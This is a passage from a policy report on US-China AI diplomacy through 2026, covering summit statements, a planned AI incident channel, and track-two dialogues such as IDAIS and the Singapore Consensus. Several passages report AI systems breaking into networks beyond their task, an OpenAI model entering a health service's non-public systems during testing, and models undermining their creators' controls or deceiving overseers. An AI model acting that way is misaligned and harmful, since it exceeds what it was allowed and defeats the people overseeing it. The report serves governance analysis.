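China answered one American request that year. In early May, a State Department official, Paul Dean, asked China and Russia to match a promise by the United States, Britain and France that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this statement in their accounts of the meeting. In July 2026, the Asia Society briefing still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

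The sentence covers only the final decision. An AI system could still misread radar data and produce a false warning of incoming missiles, and a president who relied on it would be in control only in a formal sense. Neither side can check how the other's command system works. The promise also required little change from either country, since neither was known to be planning to give a machine that decision. Its main value is that it gives later negotiators wording that both governments accepted.

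The Geneva talks did not continue after Biden left office. The Asia Society briefing attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the talks instead of institutions with technical skill and authority over frontier models. Politics may have mattered more than the briefing suggests. The new administration saw AI safety rules as an obstacle, so it had little reason to continue its predecessor's project even if the talks had been better staffed.

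### The Beijing summit of May 2026

AI returned slowly to the talks. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among the areas with good prospects for cooperation. Trump then visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to prevent non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, from misusing AI.

Keeping capable AI away from terrorists was a sensible place to start, because it did not require either government to limit its own use of AI. But it was more awkward for China than it sounds, because a serious effort would have to deal with open-weight models.

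Beijing announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but the Asia Society briefing notes that Washington had issued no matching statement by July. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry.

Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the summit had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" and called the long-term prospects promising. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from DigiChina, a forum run from Stanford University, specialists were less certain that the new channels would produce results. Mistrust was high. Shortly before the trip, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to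 defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). After the summit, the first session of the dialogue took another four months to arrange.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

On Sunday 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carries the official Chinese account, which is almost entirely about trade and ends with one short sentence on AI. Roytburg reports that four days later China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first under Trump, but the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva.

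The United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China wanted looser chip controls but did not get them.

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day state visit. At the White House, he told Trump that the two AI powers should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and work together to prevent the abuse of AI, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. His remark about guarding against each other was probably aimed at the chip controls. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

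The United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes a summit without major breakthroughs, at which the leaders also extended their trade truce by two months.

### One agreement, two texts

The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times quotes at length in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs document *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh of eight points.

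| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
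| Term for the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement mentioned |

The two accounts describe the dialogue and the channel in such similar words that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft. Neither defines an incident, lists the risks to discuss or names the officials who would attend.

The two governments disagree most clearly about what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI", and so did China's state news agency when the leaders met again in November. China may have agreed only that Americans could use their own term, or it may have politely gone along with the change at the meeting and ignored it afterwards.

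The difference could cause practical trouble. When Bessent spoke of "SI" in November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik told its readers it meant "superintelligence". An official who took that word in its usual sense might conclude that the channel did not cover an ordinary AI agent that had broken into a power company, although it is supposed to cover such incidents.

The Chinese ministry also said, outside its eight points, that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The White House wrote more about American promises and complaints about trade, including Chinese purchases of coal and shortages of rare earths, which are not on the Chinese list.

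Bessent later described a wider agenda than either text. He expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's published summary lists neither topic. Human authority should be easy to agree on in general terms, because Xi talks about human control at nearly every opportunity. Agreeing on pre-release checks would be harder, because China's compulsory filing and America's voluntary hacking tests have so little in common that both governments would have to change their systems.

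### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In late October, the two sides were reportedly discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the meeting (The Star, *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks*, 2026).

The main result on AI became public through an interview. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and he called this one of the major achievements of the trip. He described it in three slightly different ways, all quoted by AsiaOne:

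- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without "a human being involved".

The three versions promise different things. If a general orders an attack and then sends drones that choose their own targets, the first version seems to forbid this, while the third allows it because a human launched the operation. Whether the second allows it depends on whether one drone strike counts as a major action. None of the three makes clear whether a cyberattack is a military operation, although AI agents already act with less supervision in hacking than in any other field.

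"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in Lima. A soldier who approves a computer's targets every few seconds is involved, but may have little control. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always require a person to approve each strike. So the United States could probably accept the understanding without changing its weapons.

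The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is more general. According to Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi said that the two countries should step up contacts and coordination, prevent risks from AI and make sure that it always remains under human control. He did not mention the military or report any promise in that passage. His statement is compatible with what Bessent described, since human control of all AI would include military AI.

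In Lima, both governments had published the same sentence about nuclear weapons. For Shenzhen, the only public record is Bessent's recollection of a conversation between the two leaders, which he has given in three versions. He was part of Trump's team on the trip and had no obvious reason to invent the agreement, so the leaders probably did say something of the kind. But his account gives little indication of what China promised.

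BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a short item from a financial news aggregator, reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This may be the same understanding that Bessent described. The item also reports that Trump told reporters he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what the word meant.

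### The November round and the Miami summit

Both governments had promised another exchange by or in November. EconoTimes notes that they had still not announced a separate date two days before Shenzhen. No public announcement of a separate session followed.

The two governments may regard the Shenzhen summit as the exchange. The South Korean news agency Yonhap had already read the White House's wording that way in September, in a report carried by The Korea Times. If so, the governments kept to their timetable, but a conversation between presidents is no substitute for a working session, because Trump and Xi cannot work out details such as which incidents to report or whom to contact. If officials did meet in private, they have not published any result.

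The leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could give the AI dialogue a schedule and a list of tasks, though Xinhua does not link the two.

Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting this year. The agenda so far covers tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which expires in January. The two governments have announced no AI agreement for Miami. Publishing the text of the military understanding, or naming an office responsible for the incident channel, would be a small step forward.

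### What an incident channel needs

In early November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an organisation that promotes ties between the countries, that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Some people have compared it to the Cold War's "red telephone" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)).

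The Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963 was a teletype machine. Written messages were easier to translate accurately and gave leaders time to think. The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

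In the 25 years after the cable was set up, the two governments added most of the rules that an incident channel needs, and each of those rules has an equivalent for AI.

An agreement to report AI incidents would need a threshold for notification. A 1971 US-Soviet agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. That threshold is fairly clear because such events are rare and hard to overlook, but AI incidents are more common and easier to miss. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. It is unclear whether Washington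 would have had to tell Beijing if the service had been Chinese. A low threshold would produce so many warnings that officials might stop reading them carefully, while a high one could delay the first warning until the damage was done.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, whose staff worked around the clock and exchanged notifications in a standard format. The American and Chinese governments have not said who would run the AI channel. Whoever runs it will depend on companies for information, since AI incidents usually begin on a company's computers. Neither national government clearly requires developers to report these incidents, so the two governments could have a working channel and still not know that they had anything to report.

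The 1971 agreement required the side whose weapon was involved in an incident to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. A similar agreement on AI might require the country where the incident began to get the developer to shut the model down and keep its logs, and the other country to hold off retaliation for an agreed number of hours. The most basic duty is to answer the other side, which China's defence ministry did not do after the balloon incident in 2023.

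Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice of AI incidents and a common idea of how to respond, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. To the people defending a network, an AI agent that has escaped from a laboratory can look the same as one that an intelligence service sent. From 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests, so that radar operators would recognize them. Neither side can give such notice of an AI escape, because nobody plans it.

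A government that had attacked on purpose could also use the channel to call the attack an accident. The developer's logs might settle whether it was, but they would reveal how an unreleased model works, and the victim would have to share what its own defences had recorded. Open-weight models make it even harder to establish what happened. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model against an American hospital, Beijing might know nothing about it.

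So far the two governments have announced the channel but none of these four parts. Officials may have agreed on some of them in private. But keeping all four secret would make the channel much less useful, because companies and network operators will notice an incident first and would need to know at least the threshold and which offices are responsible.

The planned military memorandum might supply part of what is missing, because armed forces have more practice than finance ministries at explaining accidents to each other. It could also create confusion. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese naval network, someone would have to choose between the military line and the AI line, which would probably belong to different departments.

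Even a channel without agreed rules is better than none. Johnson sent his message in 1967 without a formal threshold, because he needed only a working line and a wish to avoid a war. The Soviet and American governments also set up the connection first, then took eight years to agree on what to report. A similar delay would be long for AI, because developers now release stronger models every few months.

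### Trump's position and his officials' proposals

Two days before the Washington summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

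Kratsios tried to reconcile the talks with the president's view by writing that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, which makes a broader agreement in Miami unlikely. In Shenzhen, Trump was still warning that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*).

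Roytburg is partly right to see a mismatch between the administration's public position and its private diplomacy. A channel between two governments creates no world body and does not slow any company down, so Trump can support it and still reject global rules. He can also support the military understanding, which limits armed forces but not developers. But Bessent's plan to discuss pre-release checks is harder to reconcile with leaving AI "exactly where it is". If the two countries agreed on such checks, American companies would face an international expectation that Congress has not yet written into law, and Kratsios would have some reason to see this as the drift he warned about.

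Trump's claim about China's position also has some basis. Xi speaks about AI risk far more than Trump does, and China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But nothing in the Chinese account of the Washington summit would require a developer in either country to stop or delay anything.

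### Can the talks last?

The best reason for hope is that both governments would suffer in an AI disaster. The analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) mention terrorists using AI and AI escaping human control. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was also encouraged that the September agreements relied on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms, which might make the relationship less dependent on Trump and Xi themselves. The two leaders still met after the November chip rule, which offers some support for this.

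Competition over AI makes the talks necessary but also limits them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI essential to global competition, which makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together". Trump said in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins". A leader who believes that has good reason to accept a warning system but refuse anything that might lose his country the lead.

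The Asia Society briefing raises a more practical concern, that the officials with authority are not the ones who understand frontier models. Bessent leads the American side because the dialogue grew out of his trade negotiations, but the Treasury has not traditionally played a major part in AI policy, and his staff is small. CAISI has the expertise, but the White House forced out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. On the Chinese side, several ministries, the security services and the army can all claim responsibility for the subject.

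This explains fairly well why progress on the incident channel has been slow. Trade negotiators can agree that a channel should exist, but they are not the right people to define a loss-of-control incident. Even so, better institutions may not be enough without political will. Trump and Xi could appoint a small technical team within weeks if they badly wanted the channel to work.

According to the briefing, useful arrangements will probably take at least one to two years. It suggests that biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for technical exchange, since neither country wants such knowledge to spread to third parties. Hacking is more sensitive, because the United States accuses China of breaking into its infrastructure and copying its models. The two governments have still started with one of the harder subjects, because most of the incidents that prompted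 the new channel were break-ins by AI agents.

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, about possible next steps. Kyle Chan, a fellow there, told EconoTimes that the countries could begin by exchanging technical information that isn't sensitive. The United States already has something of this kind to share, the method behind a filter that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency built the filter with Anthropic, whose models it has tested under top-secret conditions since April 2024. The test results are secret, but other American developers are already learning the method through an industry group. Washington could offer parts of it to Chinese developers too, after checking that those parts would not help anyone evade the filter.

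## Unofficial dialogues among scientists and former officials

Kyle Chan works for a think tank, so he can suggest exchanging technical information with China without committing the US government to anything. Diplomats use the term *track two* for organised talks among scientists, scholars and former officials from rival countries who do not speak for their governments. Talks between governments are *track one*.

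People at an unofficial, or track-two, meeting can try out an idea that no ministry has approved, and either government can disown the idea afterwards. Official negotiators have instructions, and the other side may treat anything they say as their government's position. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in one of these dialogues, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability". He also says that officials have little time for long discussions or detailed studies of a single problem.

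Some of these groups publish appeals to governments. Others meet quietly for years before they publish anything.

### From red lines to emergency plans

The best-known public series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the Bletchley summit. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists 19 signatories to the meeting's call for coordinated global action on safety research and governance.

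The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, was more specific. Its 24 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five limits:

- *Copying or improving itself.* No AI system should be able to do this "without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability.
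- *Seeking power.* No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The signatories did not define "unduly".
- *Helping to make weapons.* No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- *Cyberattacks.* No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
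- *Deception.* No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can or will cross one of the other lines.

A model crosses the limits on self-copying, cyberattacks and deception as soon as it is able to do these things, even if it never does them. By that standard, the best models have probably crossed the limit on cyberattacks, as GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins at AISI suggest. The first limit is looser than it looks, because a company can let AI do most of its research as long as people approve and assist.

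To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. The signatories also asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

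In September 2024 the group met in Venice and discussed what governments should do if prevention fails. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, hosted the meeting with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The signatories included the chair of the committee that drafts European AI standards and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. They proposed emergency agreements and institutions through which countries could coordinate. They also wanted research on verification, so that governments could check safety claims by developers and other governments. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, calls on experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting and contingency plans.

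The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai was about AI that deceives people. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted it with the Safe AI Forum. Hinton and the other signatories wrote that some systems already show an ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and red lines that an international body would help verify.

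The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt mainly with the misuse of AI. The signatories warned that within a year, attackers with very few resources would gain some hacking abilities that only states used to have, according to the full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and they wanted these rules to rest on a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". For biology, they asked for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and for research on filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight models.

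The London forecast has four months left, but it looks reasonable so far, given how cheap GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins were and how well the open-weight Kimi K3 can hack.

The requests became more practical over five meetings, and those made in London were also easier for governments to accept. The United States and China both already want to keep cyberweapons away from criminals and terrorists, whereas a limit on self-improving AI restricts a country's own companies.

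### Seven years of Brookings and Tsinghua

The longest-running dialogue on military AI involves the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It grew out of a session at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, and the first round followed that October. The two teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

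Several participants described how the dialogue works in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion. The teams published nothing for the first few years, which eased some of the pressure on them. Early on, each side wrote down how it thought AI could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue, thinks these memos were among its most useful products. They made it harder for each country to believe that the other does not understand the dangers, a belief that gives both a reason to cut corners and deploy military AI early.

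The teams also worked through imaginary crises, including accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, AI disinformation, and AI combined with nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote many of the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. The teams took turns proposing scenarios, which showed each team what the other feared most.

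Their main public products are two parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese. The teams wanted to see where their meanings differed, so they did not try to agree on every definition. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams exchanged 20 terms about AI risk, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

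The American half of Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's people or make half of its infrastructure or liveable environment unusable. In the United States, a fifth is about 68 million people. California's law applies the same term to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Agreeing on definitions is worth the work because two negotiators who promised to report "catastrophic" incidents might otherwise have very different events in mind.

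Members of both teams have also written papers on governing military AI, which Brookings published together in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson).

### Other channels

Much less is public about most other dialogues. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that American and Chinese AI experts met in Thailand in the same month as the official talks in Geneva. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also convenes track-two dialogues, according to his biography on Carnegie's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

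Europeans have mostly joined wider groups, and IDAIS has met in Europe three times. Participants at a separate meeting in Athens in 2025 discussed which AI risks are unacceptable. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas, which include weapons, hacking and loss of control, but also children's safety, AI in charge of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons and human rights. The participants did not fully agree on the specific red lines. A longer list covers more people's concerns, but it is harder to turn into a rule that Washington, Beijing and Brussels would all accept.

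### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and its government has used them to bring researchers together. It held its first conference on AI safety research in April 2025 and its second on 18 and 19 May 2026. Officials took part in the second as individuals, alongside academics and company staff, so it was not purely track two.

The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as staff from Britain's AISI, the EU's AI Office and the Chinese government institute CAICT. The list includes nobody from America's CAISI.

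The report sorts research into four areas. Researchers should find better ways to assess risks, build safer systems and control those systems in use. The fourth area, new in 2026 as a separate heading, is helping society to withstand the failures that get through. Three of the priorities bear directly on extreme risk:

- tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it;
- ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that users cannot easily train it back in;
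- ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems, since developers increasingly rely on them.

The contributors also want hardware that would let a company or state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. A deal to slow AI development would probably need something like this.

The report covers technical research and leaves out policy, which made it easier for rivals to put their names to it but also limits what it can achieve. Casper and Mindermann observe that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. If so, the companies lacked a reason to use those methods, and more research will not give them one.

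### Which topics can rivals share safely?

Casper and Mindermann compare AI safety research with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but share safety information. The comparison works only if the shared knowledge does not also help a rival build a better weapon or a stronger model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in four areas where countries already cooperate or experts have urged them to. It considers four dangers in each area: joint work might advance AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage.

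| Area | Main dangers | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may see sensitive hardware; a partner may hide a flaw that lets it cheat | Well suited |
| Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | A country may steer the standard to favour its own companies | Well suited |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers for safety research | A partner may use it to build stronger models or tamper with it | Harder |
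| Tests of what models can do | Methods that bring out a model's full ability can also help to improve it; hacking tests may reveal national secrets | Harder |

The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

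The researchers ranked the topics by judgement rather than experiment, and did not compare the benefits of working on each. The ranking therefore shows which topics they consider safest to share, but not which matter most. Tests for biological weapons may be both the riskiest to share and the most valuable. Countries could limit the risk by running their own tests and sharing only the protocol, which fits the London signatories' requests fairly well.

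By this reasoning, the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September should be one of the easier projects, because defining an incident requires neither side to reveal much. Verification looks harder, because the methods are still immature and chip controls give countries a reason to keep their computing power secret. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, warns that even in conversation, participants could accidentally disclose what their country's most dangerous models can do.

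### Did governments listen?

Unofficial texts often appear before official ones that resemble them. To show influence, one should also find a plausible route from the unofficial text to the official one, and no simpler explanation for the resemblance.

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua is the best example of unofficial talks reaching a position that national leaders later took. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, from the spring of 2024, reports that both teams agreed humans must keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi said much the same that November. In January 2025, Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said the presidents had endorsed the principle.

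However, Washington did not need the dialogue to reach this position. The Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in its 2022 nuclear policy, when Kahl was its under secretary for policy. In May 2024, American officials directly asked China to make a similar promise. The dialogue may have helped by letting Chinese experts examine the idea before their leaders had to answer.

The dialogue's effect on the official talks in Geneva is harder to see. The Brookings article expressed hope that it would help prepare governments for direct talks. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, now calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations, even though the unofficial meetings had been running for five years.

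IDAIS has a clearer influence on Chinese companies and laboratories than on the Chinese state. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and two months later his company promised in Seoul to hold back models that were too dangerous. Shanghai AI Laboratory published its framework of red and yellow lines in the same month that it co-hosted IDAIS, and its tests covered every Beijing red line except power-seeking. Its partner on that framework, Concordia AI, had pointed at the Seoul summit to the Beijing dialogue as a model. A connection is likely because the same people and organisations took part in each step, but American companies' earlier safety frameworks were another obvious model.

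Chinese leaders had chances to hear the scientists. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* reports that officials attended the Beijing meeting, and the organisers say the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a Politburo member, during the Shanghai dialogue. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026, with its red lines that nobody may cross, sounds much like the Beijing and Shanghai statements.

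But the Party also has its own advisers. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July that self-improving AI could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. China's standards committee, TC260, has also written about "recursive self-improvement", in a passage MIRI quotes. Chinese officials could have learned of the danger from Zheng, foreign companies' reports or IDAIS, and probably heard about it from all three.

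Some phrases may have passed from Chinese officials to the scientists. Beijing had for years used the language of public goods to describe projects such as the Belt and Road, its programme of building infrastructure abroad, before the Venice signatories called AI safety a "global public good". Chinese officials now speak of AI safety in similar terms. The scientists may have chosen words that they knew these officials would like.

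A month after the London meeting warned about non-state actors, Bessent proposed a protocol to keep AI away from them. The meeting may have influenced his proposal, but Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed governments that same spring, and they had little need for scientists to explain the danger.

Governments have ignored some of the dialogues' proposals. None spends a third of its AI research budget on safety, and none makes access to its market depend on an international audit. The EU requires developers to notify it of very large training runs, much as the Beijing signatories wanted, but its negotiators settled that rule in December 2023, three months before the Beijing meeting. Governments have mostly taken up ideas that required little of them or that they already favoured.

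### A small circle that cannot decide anything

Many of the same people are involved in these dialogues and documents. Six people signed all four of the first IDAIS statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave, who run AI safety organisations. Eight of the 14 members of Singapore's steering committee have signed at least one IDAIS statement, and Meserole of the Brookings dialogue is on the committee too. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report* and helped to draft the EU's Code of Practice. Because of this overlap, the documents are not separate pieces of evidence when they agree.

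Bringing the same people back has advantages, since people who have met for years can disagree without quarrelling. Meserole says the relationships the two teams had built over dinners helped them continue online during the pandemic. Singapore has also brought in many more company researchers. But people who think extreme risk is exaggerated have little reason to attend, so consensus at these meetings is weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks.

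Chinese participants may not be free to say what they think. Several work for state institutions, and a scholar who criticised the Party's policy in front of Americans would be taking a risk. In her essay in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, asks Washington to change its mindset but asks nothing comparable of Beijing. Still, what Chinese experts feel able to say shows foreigners roughly what officials will tolerate. They also don't always agree with the Americans, and Hass found them more doubtful that AI would soon, or ever, match people at most tasks. Western participants who work for companies may also be less free to speak because of their employers.

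The American team's weakness is that its connections may be less useful under Trump, because Kahl, Hass and Edelman all held posts under Obama or Biden. But the dialogue began during Trump's first term and has continued during his second.

Edelman accepts that nobody at these meetings can commit a government. He argues that a track-two group can give officials better ideas than they would otherwise have, but never more access. Governments can disown the ideas raised at these meetings, but that also lets them ignore those ideas. The groups are therefore most useful where leaders have agreed on something but left the details open.

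The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is a good example, because Bessent did not explain how a human must be "involved". The American glossary already has a stricter term, "meaningful human control", which requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target and the weapon to act lawfully. Approving a computer's targets without checking them would probably not meet that standard. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, has suggested that track-two experts work out which other powerful weapons should stay under human control, as nuclear weapons do. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to go through each step of a nuclear decision and identify where AI would be too dangerous.

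## International summits, the UN and China's new AI organisation

Governments also discuss AI in larger groups, where signatures and votes leave a public record of what each one accepts. In the main series of AI summits, the United States, China, the EU and Britain have all signed a joint statement twice, in 2023 and 2026, but only the 2023 statement contained a warning of catastrophe.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

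Britain hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and invited China despite objections from some Conservative politicians. The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It expressed particular concern about hacking, biotechnology and models that do not do what people intend. The signatories promised little beyond further research and summits.

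At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers agreed to work out thresholds at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples included models that help terrorists get chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The United States, Britain and the EU signed. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign, although a Chinese company, Zhipu, was among the 16 AI developers that made separate commitments there.

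The ministers hoped to have proposals for these thresholds ready by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. But the French hosts wanted to talk about jobs, energy and access to AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement along with the EU. The statement praised the earlier summits' safety work in one sentence and promised to keep addressing risks to reliable information, but set no thresholds.

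The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President Vance used the summit to attack excessive regulation. The British government objected that the text did too little, because it was too vague about global governance and avoided harder questions of national security. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to the new administration in Washington.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, about 90 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. The declaration called in general terms for secure and robust systems, and favoured voluntary industry measures.

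| Summit | Text on extreme risk | US | China | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Warning of catastrophic harm | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Plan for shared thresholds of severe risk | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
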